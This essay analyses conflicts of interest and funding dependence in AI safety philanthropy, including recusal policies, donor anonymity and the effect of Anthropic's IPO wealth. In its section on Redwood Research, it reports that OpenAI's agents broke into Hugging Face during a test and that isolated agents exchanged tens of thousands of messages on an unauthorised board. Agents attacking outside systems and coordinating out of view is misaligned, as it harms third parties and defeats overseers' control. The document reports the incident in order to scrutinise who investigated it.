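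Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* lists wide networks as one of the things regrantors offer, so a regrantor without conflicts would probably also have fewer projects to suggest.

The AI Safety Research Fund is much harsher. In its prospectus, it claimed to have no ties to AI companies and accused most of the field's funders of acting as "a revolving door for major AI labs". It was competing with those funders for donations at the time. One of the first groups it planned to support, Aether, had four outside advisers, one of whom worked at Google DeepMind. That tie is weak and doesn't contradict the fund's claim about itself, but it suggests that alignment groups with no connection to an AI company are hard to find.

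### Advisers with ties to a donor or a recipient

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, advises the Alignment Project and sits on the board of OpenAI, one of its donors. Transformer mentioned both roles when the fund launched in July 2025. As of September 2026, he chaired the board committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. But the UK AI Security Institute gave only his university post when it listed the fund's advisers in June 2026.

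Kolter's tie to OpenAI probably had little effect on the first round. He became an adviser more than six months before OpenAI publicly became a donor, and the advisers' stated job is to guide the fund's direction and research focus. According to the UK AI Security Institute, expert reviewers and a "moderation board" assessed the full proposals, although Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* described the advisory board as leading the project. The tie would matter more in a later round if Kolter were advising on research priorities while OpenAI was deciding whether to give again.

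Applicants can't tell what UK AISI does about such ties. Its guidance for them has no rule on recusal, the withdrawal of a conflicted person from a decision. None of the 74 questions in the Q&A it published in July 2025 mentions conflicts of interest, though one covers concerns about an assigned Research Sponsor. UK AISI may well have internal rules, as government bodies usually do.

The OpenAI Foundation handled a similar overlap more openly when Paul Christiano joined its board. Christiano, an alignment researcher, is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on testing frontier models. The announcement of his appointment included a note that, as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Readers can therefore see both the limits on his government role and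 the drawback, which is that the government can no longer use one of its most experienced evaluators to evaluate any company's models.

Advisers can have ties to recipients too. Yoshua Bengio advises the Alignment Project, which gave a grant to his nonprofit, LawZero. The Institute's list of advisers includes his posts at the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila, but not LawZero. None of this suggests that Bengio took part in the decision, and barring LawZero would have excluded one of the fund's more unusual projects. The Institute could still have disclosed the tie next to the grant and explained how it kept him out of the decision.

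### A regrantor employed by an AI company

Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, directed more money than almost anyone else in Manifund's latest regranting cycle. Manifund listed his employer beside his name when it announced its first ten regrantors for 2025. Another of the ten worked for the funder Longview, and several worked for research groups that raise money from the same donors as the applicants.

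A DeepMind employee could favour research that DeepMind can use, or avoid funding its critics. Nanda's grants don't show an obvious pattern of either. Manifund's public list shows he directed about $450,000 between April 2025 and May 2026, including $200,000 to Forethought. He wrote on the grant page that he had asked Forethought to apply. But the list can't show which projects critical of DeepMind he might have funded if he had worked elsewhere.

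His ties to applicants may matter more. In May 2026 he gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning". The title suggests that the project came from researchers he mentors at the MATS training programme. Regranting exists to use the kind of knowledge a mentor has about whether such a project deserves money, but a mentor would also find it harder than a stranger would to say no.

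The rules of Manifold for Charity, the charity behind Manifund, also let regrantors write a proposal on a recipient's behalf and then recommend money for it (*Process for selecting grantees*). Donors can't veto a regrantor's choices, because Manifund thinks a veto would slow everyone down without improving the grants much. This protects researchers from donors, but it leaves Manifund's own approval as the only check on a regrantor's conflicts of interest.

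Recipients have their own rules about such ties. Transluce accepted $10,000 of someone else's money that Nanda directed to it. METR would presumably have had to refuse the same grant, because it bans donations directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

### A charity that does research and sponsors it

The AI Alignment Foundation is a US charity that the company AE Studio founded to pursue neglected ideas in alignment. It runs its own research projects with money from the UK AI Security Institute, the Amaranth Foundation, Anthropic and others. It also offers grants and fiscal sponsorship to independent researchers, so it may have to assess applications from people who compete with its own staff.

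One of its projects studies "self-other overlap", a method of training a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope that it will deceive people less. Suppose an outside researcher asks the Foundation for $80,000 to test whether the method stops working in larger models. The people best able to assess her proposal are those whose work the results might discredit. They may welcome the test, but she has reason to worry. If the Foundation also sponsored her under Model A, it would be her legal employer and might own her code.

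The Foundation's relationship with AE Studio raises a different question, which is whether charity-funded research directed by a company serves the public. AE Studio is a consulting business that once put its profits into brain-computer interfaces and later moved towards alignment because it expected advanced AI sooner, according to *The Neglected Approaches Approach*. The two organisations run an eight-week fellowship that gives each fellow a $12,000 stipend, and AE Studio's alignment team sets the research direction, according to *AIAF Fellowship 2026*. If a charity paid 20 fellows (an invented number), it would spend $240,000 on stipends for research that a company directs. That can be proper if the work serves the public, but the charity's board should include enough people from outside the company to decide whether it does.

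AE Studio offers recruits "none of the incentives of the race to superintelligence". The claim has some merit, because AE Studio's income comes largely from consulting and it doesn't need to beat Anthropic or OpenAI to a better model. But the foundation it created takes money from Anthropic, and so has a financial reason not to offend it.

These overlaps aren't evidence that the Foundation has treated anyone unfairly, and FAR.AI also does its own research while funding other people's. A charity in this position could have outside reviewers judge any proposal that competes with its own work. It could also set the budget for outsiders before it sees their applications, so that rejecting one doesn't leave more money for its own staff.

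### What the written policies require

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, in the public summary available in June 2026, requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of their relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and recommends how to handle each conflict, with measures ranging from telling the other people who approve the grant to full recusal. Staff should normally refuse gifts from grantees, and must declare any gift worth more than $50 that they can't refuse. Coefficient Giving discourages staff from joining grantees' boards. The policy covers staff, so it doesn't apply to the donors' own investments.

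The legal team's role may have become slightly weaker. Under the 2025 *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, issued when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy, the team listed "material conflicts" that required investigators to take particular steps. In the 2026 summary the team "recommends" steps, but both versions also refer to "required" ones, so the practice may not have changed.

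The Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft conflict-of-interest policy relied mainly on public disclosure. A manager would have to withdraw if the applicant was a close relative or had been their partner within the past year. For most other ties, including sharing a house, the manager could still vote, but the fund would have to disclose the tie when it announced the grant.

EA Funds, which ran the fund, also used interim internal rules that were nearly the opposite. A manager with a significant tie had to tell the fund's chair about it and, by default, leave the discussion and not vote. The manager could still answer colleagues' questions, as a reference would, and nobody had to publish the conflict.

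| | What people must declare | Who decides on recusal | Published with the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (2026) | Family, partners, close friends, sources of income, past employers, mentors and mentees | The legal team recommends, after consulting leadership | The summary doesn't require it |
| Long-Term Future Fund (2020 draft) | Family, partners, housemates, close friends, major collaborators | The draft sets a rule for common cases and leaves the rest to the manager | Yes, for most ties where the manager still votes |
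| EA Funds (interim rules) | Any tie that could seriously bias judgement, or appear to | Recusal is the default, and the chair handles exceptions | Optional |

The rules give different results in an ordinary case. Suppose Maya, a fund manager, receives an $80,000 application from Tom. They worked together at a laboratory until eighteen months ago and spent several hundred hours on a joint project. They're friendly but not close.

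Coefficient Giving's policy doesn't list former colleagues among the relationships that staff must declare, but it does cover any other interest that could cause a conflict, and it encourages staff to declare when in doubt. Maya would probably declare the tie, and the legal team might ask for a second reviewer. Her colleagues would then know about the tie, but the public might not.

The Long-Term Future Fund's draft required disclosure, but not recusal, after more than 50 hours on a joint project, so Maya could lead the investigation and vote for the grant. Under EA Funds' interim rules, she would normally hand the application to someone else and tell them what she knew about Tom.

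GovAI described a stricter rule on an older web page, which still called GovAI a sponsored project. People with moderate or strong conflicts had to withdraw from the decision, and those with strong conflicts also had to keep their opinions to themselves. Under this rule, Maya could advise on Tom's case only if her conflict counted as moderate. If it counted as strong, the decision-makers would not hear her opinion, even though she knew Tom's work best.

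Raft, a fiscal sponsor that isn't specific to AI, has rules for insiders who want money for themselves, which isn't the main purpose of any of the rules above. People who help run a grant programme can apply to it only if they announce that they intend to, take no part in that round's decisions and ask for no more than the average grant. Together, insiders can receive at most 5% of the money, or $20,000 of a $400,000 round. The cap would suit a fund whose advisers sometimes apply for grants, but not a body like the AI Alignment Foundation, which exists partly to do its own research.

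### Whether to exclude conflicted experts

The best argument against recusal is that it removes the people who know most. A 2024 version of Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* held that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft reported that, in its writer's experience, once a manager withdrew, nobody else argued for the project and it usually failed. This would give researchers a reason to avoid getting to know grantmakers, and grantmakers a reason to avoid the projects that interested them most.

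He also doubted that recusal would make decisions more independent. The managers worked part-time and could spend no more than about an hour together on each grant. If Maya stepped aside, her colleagues might take her word that Tom was good and vote for him. The record would then show a decision without a conflict, although her opinion had settled it.

Several people who commented on the draft disagreed. One pointed out that the remaining managers could still vote for a good project, and would have to investigate it properly instead of relying on a friend. Another thought recusal would make friendships less awkward, because applicants wouldn't have to wonder whether their friends were judging them. An anonymous poster suggested recruiting managers from outside the San Francisco Bay Area's social scene, and asked for a rule to protect applicants with ties to several managers, since the best-connected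 could otherwise become impossible to fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process avoids much of this trouble. In an earlier round that distributed $9.6 million, recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and the group voted on them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't join the discussion or direct money to it. Since any other recommender could fund the project alone, losing one supporter rarely stopped it from being funded. A recusal is more likely to block funding when a committee needs a majority.

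For most funds, a sensible compromise is to let Maya supply facts in writing but not vote, and to pay an outside specialist when nobody else understands the subject. A $1,000 review would add 1.25% to the cost of an $80,000 grant. It would add 50% to the cost of a $2,000 travel grant, which is too much, so the fund could instead let Maya decide and publish her connection to Tom. Finding a specialist may be harder than paying for one, because the few people qualified to review the work may also know Tom.

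### Whether disclosure helps

Declaring a conflict to colleagues helps if they then act differently. They might give Maya's vote less weight, or phone two people who have worked with Tom more recently. If they're too busy to do either, her declaration doesn't change the decision.

Publishing conflicts of interest helps donors. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's draft conflict-of-interest policy compared the fund to a public company, whose many small investors know only what it publishes. He compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, because it advised a few people who could ask it anything. The draft's author said Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing most of its conflicts because doing so was too burdensome. The commenter replied that he now trusted Open Philanthropy's work significantly less.

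Two of the four regrantors who backed Lightcone Infrastructure disclosed conflicts of interest on Manifund's grant page. Lauren Mangla wrote that she worked at the AI Futures Project, which was working with Lightcone on new projects. Thomas Larsen, whom Manifund lists under the same employer, also added a conflict note. Together they gave $60,000, or 44% of the four regrantors' total. These disclosures will probably lead readers to treat the four endorsements as somewhat less independent than they first appear.

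But the conflict notes appear in the regrantors' comments, which some grants don't have. The index of grants gives only the date, regrantor, project and amount. If a grant has no note, a reader can't tell whether the regrantor had no tie or didn't mention one. A compulsory yes-or-no box for conflicts would fix that.

Privacy is a stronger objection. The 2020 draft would have required the fund to publish a manager's past relationship with a grantee if it had lasted, say, more than two weeks. An applicant shouldn't have to reveal a former partner's name to get a research grant. A fund could publish that one manager had a personal tie and didn't vote, without identifying the manager or the kind of tie.

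Disclosure would be most useful if someone tracked how the grants turned out. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, 30 of them with a declared tie. Three years later, outside assessors find that 15 of those 30 produced useful research (50%), compared with 42 of the other 70 (60%). A gap that size could easily be chance, so the assessors would need several years of grants to draw a conclusion. They would also learn nothing about the applicants without ties whom the fund turned down. The 2020 draft proposed a looser version of this, which was to publish conflicts for a while and let donors judge whether they had led to bad grants. But donors need a published account of each grant to do that, and the fund's narrative accounts didn't cover its last two years.

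### What the public can see of a gift

Conflict policies cover the people who choose grants. To find a tie between a project and a donor, outsiders also need to know who paid, and whether they can learn this depends on how the donor gave the money.

| How the money moves | Does the public see the donor? | Does the public see the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to a Model A project | Only if the sponsor or donor announces it | The project has no tax return of its own, and its money is part of the sponsor's totals |
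| Grant from a donor-advised fund | No, only the charity that runs the account | Yes, if it's a US organisation and received over $5,000 |
| Grant on a public charity's Form 990 | No, the charity can remove donors' names from the public copy | US organisations that received over $5,000, but not individuals by name |
| Grant on Manifund's open page | The page names the regrantor but not the donors behind the budget | Yes, with the amount and month |

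Form 990 is the annual return that most large US charities file with the IRS and must show to anyone who asks. It lists grants to US organisations by name, but grants to individuals appear only as totals, and foreign organisations generally appear by region. A grant to a laboratory in Oxford, for example, may appear only as a grant to Europe. The form also records whether the charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but not whether the policy is adequate. A separate schedule covers certain grants to insiders and business deals with them, so some payments between a charity and its founder's company would be listed there.

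The return also arrives late. A charity that keeps calendar-year accounts and makes a grant in January 2026 can, with the usual extension, file as late as November 2027. By then the researchers may have finished the project. Private foundations have to disclose more, because their public returns name large donors as well as grantees.

Passing money through several intermediaries hides the donor more thoroughly. Suppose an employee of an AI company puts $500,000 into a donor-advised fund and recommends a grant to a pooled fund, which later gives $400,000 to a sponsor for one of its Model A projects. The return filed by the donor-advised fund's charity shows a grant to the pooled fund, the pooled fund's return shows one to the sponsor, and the sponsor's return shows its total income. Although each charity has reported correctly, nobody reading all three returns could connect the employee to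 the project.

An open grant page shows who chose the project and often why, which Form 990 doesn't. If Manifund lists self-funded regrantors in the same way as the others, their grant pages will also show who paid, because the regrantor is the donor.

### When a disclosed body has undisclosed donors

Intermediaries can hide donors in American election spending. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, gives money to three super PACs. These political committees can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising but must name their donors. Public First Action doesn't have to name its own donors because it is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. The super PACs can therefore truthfully report Public First Action as the donor, and voters don't learn who supplied the money.

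According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* (2026), at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from people the public can't identify. The money came through Public First Action, whose only publicly known donor was Anthropic. Anthropic gave $20 million on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from others. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. Six people had also given directly to the super PACs under their own names. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 and told Transformer that the use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard".

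Anthropic's condition may also achieve less than it seems to. If Anthropic's money pays for polling and staff, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Similarly, a company might bar a research laboratory from using its grant to study the company's products, but the laboratory could spend the grant on rent and another donor's money on the study.

Transformer found the secrecy ironic, since Public First Action wants AI companies to be more transparent. It also noted that the main opposing super PAC, Leading the Future, named all its donors, though that group funds its own 501(c)(4), which doesn't name its donors.

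Research charities face tighter limits on political work than 501(c)(4) groups, and they must confidentially give the IRS the names of their large donors, which 501(c)(4) groups have not had to do since 2020. Most importantly, routing money through a 501(c)(4) defeats voters' legal right to know who funds a super PAC, whereas nobody has a similar right to know who funds an alignment laboratory. Even so, readers learn roughly as little about the original donors from a laboratory that lists a pooled fund among its supporters as from a super PAC that lists Public First Action.

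### The case for anonymous donors

Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. A person known to give away millions will get requests from strangers and friends. An employee of an AI company who funds research critical of that company could damage their career, and might give nothing if the gift had to be public.

Anonymity can even protect the research, because a scientist who doesn't know who is paying can't shape a proposal to please them. This removes some of the self-censorship that worries people who refuse company money. But it works only if the donor stays silent and nobody guesses who they are, and guessing is easy in a field where two or three people supply much of the money.

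Anonymous donations make conflicts of interest harder to check. METR bans donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it can't enforce the ban on anonymous gifts from a donor-advised fund unless it refuses all such gifts or asks the charity that runs the fund to confirm where the donor works. Readers of a favourable study can't check whether an anonymous funder owned shares in the company that made the model.

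Most of these reasons for anonymity concern the donor's name, but readers mainly need to know about the donor's interests. An intermediary could learn every large donor's identity, check it against the grants, and publish the share of its money that came from current and former staff of each AI company. A fund might report that 35% of its donations came from Anthropic employees. That figure would identify nobody if there were forty such donors, but if there were only two, their colleagues could probably work out who they were. The fund would then have to use a broader category, such as employees of all frontier developers, or ask the donors' permission to be more exact.

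## Can research be independent when its donors' wealth depends on AI companies?

A research group that refuses all money from AI companies can still depend on their success if its donors own shares in them. These donors may be employees, early investors, or a foundation that owns part of a company. The company doesn't choose the grants, but the donors have less to give when its share price falls, and they may find it hard to believe that the business that made them rich is doing harm.

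Many of these donors became much richer on paper when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The new wealth could lead donors to favour one company's outlook, and grants could dry up if AI shares crash. A separate worry, which predates the listing, is that one very large funder sets the field's agenda. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

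### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The shares sold for $83 at the listing, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which cites TechCrunch.

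The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns and controls. Anthropic chose this form over a 501(c)(3) charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. A company like this doesn't file a charity's public return, so outsiders will learn about its grants mostly from what Anthropic and the recipients choose to announce.

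Money from the fund is company money, so METR would have to refuse it under its existing policy, and FAR.AI would presumably count it towards its 10% limit. Anthropic could distance itself somewhat from the grants by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the fund's managers. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body designed to help it achieve its public benefit mission.

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which KSL values at $112 billion at the listing price. But Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them. A charity that hired staff because it expected a pledged donation would have no claim to the money if the founder later chose another cause.

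Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, and about half of its staff take part, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026). UA.News reports that the company gives three times the amount donated by longer-serving employees and an equal amount for newer ones. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September.

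The match makes it harder to separate an employee's gift from the company's. If a long-serving employee gives $100,000 of shares and Anthropic adds $300,000, three quarters of the money comes from Anthropic. A research group that accepts money from employees but not from their employer would have to decide whether to turn down the match. METR avoids this problem by refusing money from both the employees and the company.

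Some of these shares will go into donor-advised funds. KSL reports that Daffy, which runs such funds, is one of Anthropic's partners. Employees can't take back a gift to a fund as they could a pledge, but the money may not reach a researcher for years. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects this generation to give more quickly than earlier ones, and he may be right, but his business benefits if people believe him.

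According to UA.News, TechCrunch estimates that about $156 billion could go to charity: $80 billion through the company's fund, $23 billion from employees and $53 billion in matching shares. The estimate depends on the share price and on everyone keeping their promises, and it doesn't seem to include the co-founders' $112 billion.

Much of this money will go to causes other than alignment. At least one co-founder plans to support a US government savings programme for children, and charities that work on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing to receive donations. Still, 1% of $156 billion would be $1.56 billion, not far below the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table for all AI safety funding in 2026.

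### When the shares can become grants

Most insiders can't sell their shares yet because lock-up agreements stop them from selling for a period after a listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the dates in Anthropic's prospectus. Insiders other than the founders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day and about 1.6 billion within 76 days. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes in mid-May at the latest, after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier.

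The co-founders can transfer up to 29% of their locked-up shares from that point, but must generally keep the rest until after the third-quarter results or for a year after the prospectus. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, have already each sold over $280 million of shares to the banks running the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

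Ordinary employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days after making the plan before they can sell. According to KSL, many employees also can't give away most of their shares before spring.

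A pass-through funder that relies on these donors will probably receive its money in bursts. An employee who hears in March that a laboratory is about to run out of money may not be able to sell any shares until May. A fund that wants to make urgent grants therefore needs cash in reserve, and it would be rash to promise salaries that depend on shares donors cannot yet sell.

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to list, so OpenAI's shares have no public market. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake estimated earlier in 2026 to be worth roughly $220 billion. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, or about 0.1% of that. The foundation is also interested in the life sciences, for which it hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving.

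Unlike a donor with a few shares, the Foundation also oversees OpenAI through its board, so it could in principle fund a study that criticises decisions its own directors approved. A grant from the Foundation isn't formally a grant from the company, but a researcher who wants to be independent of OpenAI has good reason to treat it as one.

| Source of money | Who decides where it goes | What could delay or reduce it |
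|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Company priorities and the share price |
| Co-founders' pledges | Each co-founder | A change of mind, and lock-ups that last into late 2027 for most shares |
| Employees' gifts and the match | The employee, or the charity that holds the account on the employee's advice | Lock-ups, trading plans and the share price |
| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's board | OpenAI's value, and the lack of a public market for its shares |

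### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if they try to, had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

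In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, published in The Next Web, Stan (2026) concludes that scrutiny of frontier AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the amount of scrutiny will rise and fall with the companies' share prices. Coefficient Giving pays for the investigators and expects much of philanthropy's new money to come from the companies they investigate. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had said that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public.

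For Redwood's investigation, this is at most partly true. Stan wrote in September, more than two months before Anthropic listed, so the listing can't have paid for the grant. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, owe their fortune to Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. Facebook's parent, Meta, also builds AI models, so that fortune isn't entirely separate from the industry. The couple also invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but didn't say which nonprofit.

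Several parties could have put pressure on Redwood. OpenAI could have limited what the investigators saw, or declined to invite them back. Coefficient Giving could have refused to renew Redwood's $36 million grant. Losing it would have hurt, since five of the funders in Manifund's table each expect to give less than that in all of 2026. Tuna and Moskovitz could have asked Coefficient Giving to spend less on AI safety. A fall in OpenAI's value couldn't have stopped the investigation, because Redwood already had its grant.

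Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so a funder whose founders had invested in Anthropic had no obvious reason to want a gentle report on OpenAI, and might even have gained from a harsh one. An investigation of Anthropic by a group that relied on Coefficient Giving would be a much better test of Stan's argument.

OpenAI, METR and Redwood all published reports on 26 August. According to Fortune, they found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Nothing in these findings suggests that the investigators went easy on OpenAI. But investigators can go easy on a company by leaving out questions, such as whether managers ignored a warning, and outsiders would need the investigators' access to notice.

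METR's examination of the same incident helped because METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. If Redwood had left out something important because of its funding, METR might well have exposed the omission. But METR's work doesn't provide the same check on how relying on OpenAI for access could influence research, because both groups did so.

Stan's argument is stronger for the future. If new AI wealth pays for most investigators by 2028, a crash could reduce the number of investigations even if no donor asks anyone to soften a report.

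### When donors share a company's outlook

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the most direct difficulty. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and it requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might become reviewers. (Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.)

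A reviewer that owns no shares can still depend on people who do. Imagine a nonprofit with 40 donors at Anthropic, each of whom owns $5 million of shares and gives $100,000 a year. A critical report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost each donor $250,000, or two and a half years of donations. Even if the donors sincerely want honest reviews, the nonprofit's director would know that publishing such a report could put $4 million a year in funding at risk.

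People who join an AI company mostly believe, or at least accept, that building advanced AI carefully is better than leaving it to someone else. Selling their shares would remove their financial interest, but they could still prefer to fund research that fits this belief. Karnofsky has argued for helping "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". That is a reasonable position, because companies are more likely to adopt safety measures that require less sacrifice. But if every donor holds it, nobody will fund research into whether companies should slow down.

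Transformer says it is reasonable to suspect that critics such as PauseAI and MIRI, a long-established research institute, will get little of this money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation doesn't establish the motive, since a funder with no connection to Anthropic might also have turned the group down because it disagreed with its aims or thought its campaigns ineffective.

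Most of this is still prediction, because the employees haven't yet been able to give away most of their shares. They may also be more varied than their critics expect. Dagens PS cites a Financial Times count of over 60 current and former employees who have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, a charity associated with effective altruism. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, so the pledgers are a small minority, although they may give far more than most of their colleagues.

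Philanthropic advisers could narrow the range again. Newly wealthy employees have little time to study laboratories, so many will ask someone for a list of which to fund. KSL quotes an animal charity's director who thinks relationships with these advisers may matter more than relationships with the employees themselves. Transformer expects Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Effective Institutions Project and Astralis to benefit. But Astralis has a rule against taking money from AI companies' staff, which should exclude it. Employees who want advice will therefore lose the adviser most likely to disagree with them.

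### What happens if AI shares crash

The value of a pledge of Anthropic shares can change quickly. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). Because Anthropic matches donations in shares, the match loses value along with the gift. If an employee had pledged 10,000 shares with a three-to-one match, the gift and match together would have been worth $4.46 million at the opening price and $3.28 million at the later close. A laboratory that had budgeted for the first figure would be $1.18 million short, roughly the cost of six researchers at $200,000 each.

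A bad first week of trading is weak evidence about a share's long-run price. The Straits Times notes that Facebook also fell below its offer price on its second day of trading, in 2012. Facebook shares later funded most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Anthropic's shares have mostly risen in price too. When Transformer valued the co-founders' pledges using the company's value in February 2026, they came to $37.8 billion, about a third of the November figure. Even so, a research group can't rely on a long-run average when it signs a three-year lease.

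Austin Chen suspected that Moskovitz's and Jaan Tallinn's wealth depends heavily on AI, so he asked what a crash would do to the field. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, and his approach has roughly been to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Lightcone Commons, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving have separate staff and different procedures, but a fall in AI shares could reduce all their budgets at once.

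New groups would probably suffer most. A foundation with $10 billion that spends 5% of its assets each year has a budget of $500 million. If it has already promised $200 million of that to existing grantees, it has $300 million left for new grants. If its assets then halve, its budget falls to $250 million and it has only $50 million for new grants, a cut of 83%.

Such a crash would differ from the collapse of FTX in its effect on past donations. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the research group SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back past donations if the AI industry collapsed, because employees had earned their shares legitimately. Researchers would lose future grants but would not have to repay those they had already spent.

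A crash would arguably also reduce the need for safety research, because companies with less money would build less powerful systems and take longer to build them. If so, it makes sense for a safety fund to own AI shares, because its wealth would rise and fall with the pace of AI progress, and so with the need for safety research. Charitable investors call this mission hedging.

The argument has some force over a decade, but much less over a year or two. A company's share price can halve because interest rates rise, while the company goes on training models. Systems already in use would still need testing. A developer under financial pressure might also cut its own safety team, which would make outside research more important. Researchers who leave the field during a bad year may not come back when prices recover.

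### One funder's weight

Manifund roughly estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the field's money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution was larger than what ten of the other twelve funders in Manifund's table each expect to give in all of 2026.

A funder this size can shape the field without intending to. Researchers read its calls for proposals before they choose a topic, and smaller funders may wonder what it knows about a group it has rejected. If five funders each had a 50% chance of rejecting a group, the chance that all five would reject it is about 3% if they decided independently, but 50% if the other four always followed the largest.

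In 2025 the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for AI safety laws, had to appeal for donations after its traditional donors declined to fund it. When several donors refuse a group, they may each have found the same weakness, such as poor results or a strategy likely to backfire, or they may share a preference for certain kinds of work. Grantmakers who come mostly from research, for example, may find research proposals easier to judge and may know the applicants personally. A written scoring system would help outsiders tell which explanation applies, because a rejected group could see whether it lost marks for the quality of its work or for the kind of work it does.

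Open Philanthropy's lukeprog defended its priorities publicly in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and that public argument was necessary but only a small part of the work. The results he listed included government AI safety institutes, company safety policies and some technical research. He may well be right, but if the largest funder is wrong, a group that believes in public campaigning has few other sources of funding, and the funder would have few failed experiments from which to learn of its mistake.

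The Center for AI Policy did advocacy, so its case applies to alignment research only by analogy. A theorist with an unfashionable approach is in a similar position, but she may find funding more easily, because Manifund's regrantors or the Survival and Flourishing Fund could support her on one person's judgement, and she costs much less to fund than a lobbying operation.

New AI wealth could reduce or increase Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding, depending on where donors send their money, and could make the field more exposed to a crash. If Anthropic's employees gave $1 billion a year through their own advisers and regrantors, and Coefficient Giving's budget didn't change, its share would fall from about 54% to 35%. If the same $1 billion went through Coefficient Giving's funds, which are now open to outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, its share would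 rise to 70%. Berger said in July that his organisation might grow a lot, but that he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

### Money that arrives before anyone can use it

Leicht argues in *The Flood* that American AI politics may soon have more money than good places to spend it. He says only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to use large donations, and they mostly follow the same strategy. Newly rich AI company employees would then have two poor options: giving to those few groups until the money provoked a backlash, or holding off. He wants them to fund a wider range of organisations early, including ones that appeal to politicians the present groups can't reach.

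Leicht admits to some bias, because he liked a draft bill that the leading groups opposed. His subject also differs from alignment research, since large amounts of political money give opponents something to attack, whereas few voters will object to a second grant for a mathematics department. But alignment research may have a similar shortage of organisations. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, once wrote that a lack of grantmakers had limited its spending, and that he and his colleagues had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

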